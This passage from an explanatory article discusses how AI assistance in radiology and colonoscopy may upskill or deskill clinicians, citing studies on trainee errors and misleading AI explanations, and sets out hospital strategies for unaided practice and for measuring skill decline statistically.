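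*Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and Benini, 2025) found that AI support reduced radiology trainees' errors in scoring disease severity and increased agreement between them by 22%. The trainees resisted the AI's mistakes when those were large enough, but it is unclear how they would handle subtler ones.

Beginners may be more vulnerable to misleading AI explanations. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 novice medical students to receive different AI explanations or none. Misleading explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, and correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy.

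The difference may lie in how people use the tool. AI Consult responded after the clinician had made a decision, so the clinician could compare that decision with the AI's feedback. Polyp software marks the image while the doctor is still searching, so the doctor can leave part of the search to it. No study has tested this explanation directly, but it is another reason for clinicians to form their own judgment first when time allows.

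#### What hospitals can do

Some loss of skill may be acceptable. *Radiology Training Faces an AI Skills Shift* argues that when AI performs a task more reliably, radiologists can focus on work where human judgment adds more, but that training must still protect their ability to interpret images independently. A hospital can decide which skills to preserve by identifying those that staff need to review the AI's output or to treat patients when the software fails. Trainees should learn those skills before they rely on AI for the same task.

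One option is to schedule regular sessions without AI. If the AI helps patients, those seen in these sessions lose the benefit. The sessions may also not be enough to maintain skills, since the Polish doctors were still doing hundreds of colonoscopies without AI when their detection rate fell.

Doctors can practise without AI more safely on past cases with known answers, because no patient's care depends on them. A radiologist could read 20 old X-rays without AI every few months and see the right answer after each one. For procedures such as colonoscopy, doctors can practise on recorded video, though this trains visual recognition more than manual skill. Hospitals can also combine unaided practice with the drills they need for software failures.

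Measuring a decline in skill is harder than providing practice. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each period. Few doctors do that many in a year, so a hospital has to monitor the whole department, and preferably pool its figures with other hospitals. An individual doctor's poor result on old cases is a reason for more practice, but it is too weak to prove that AI has eroded their skill.
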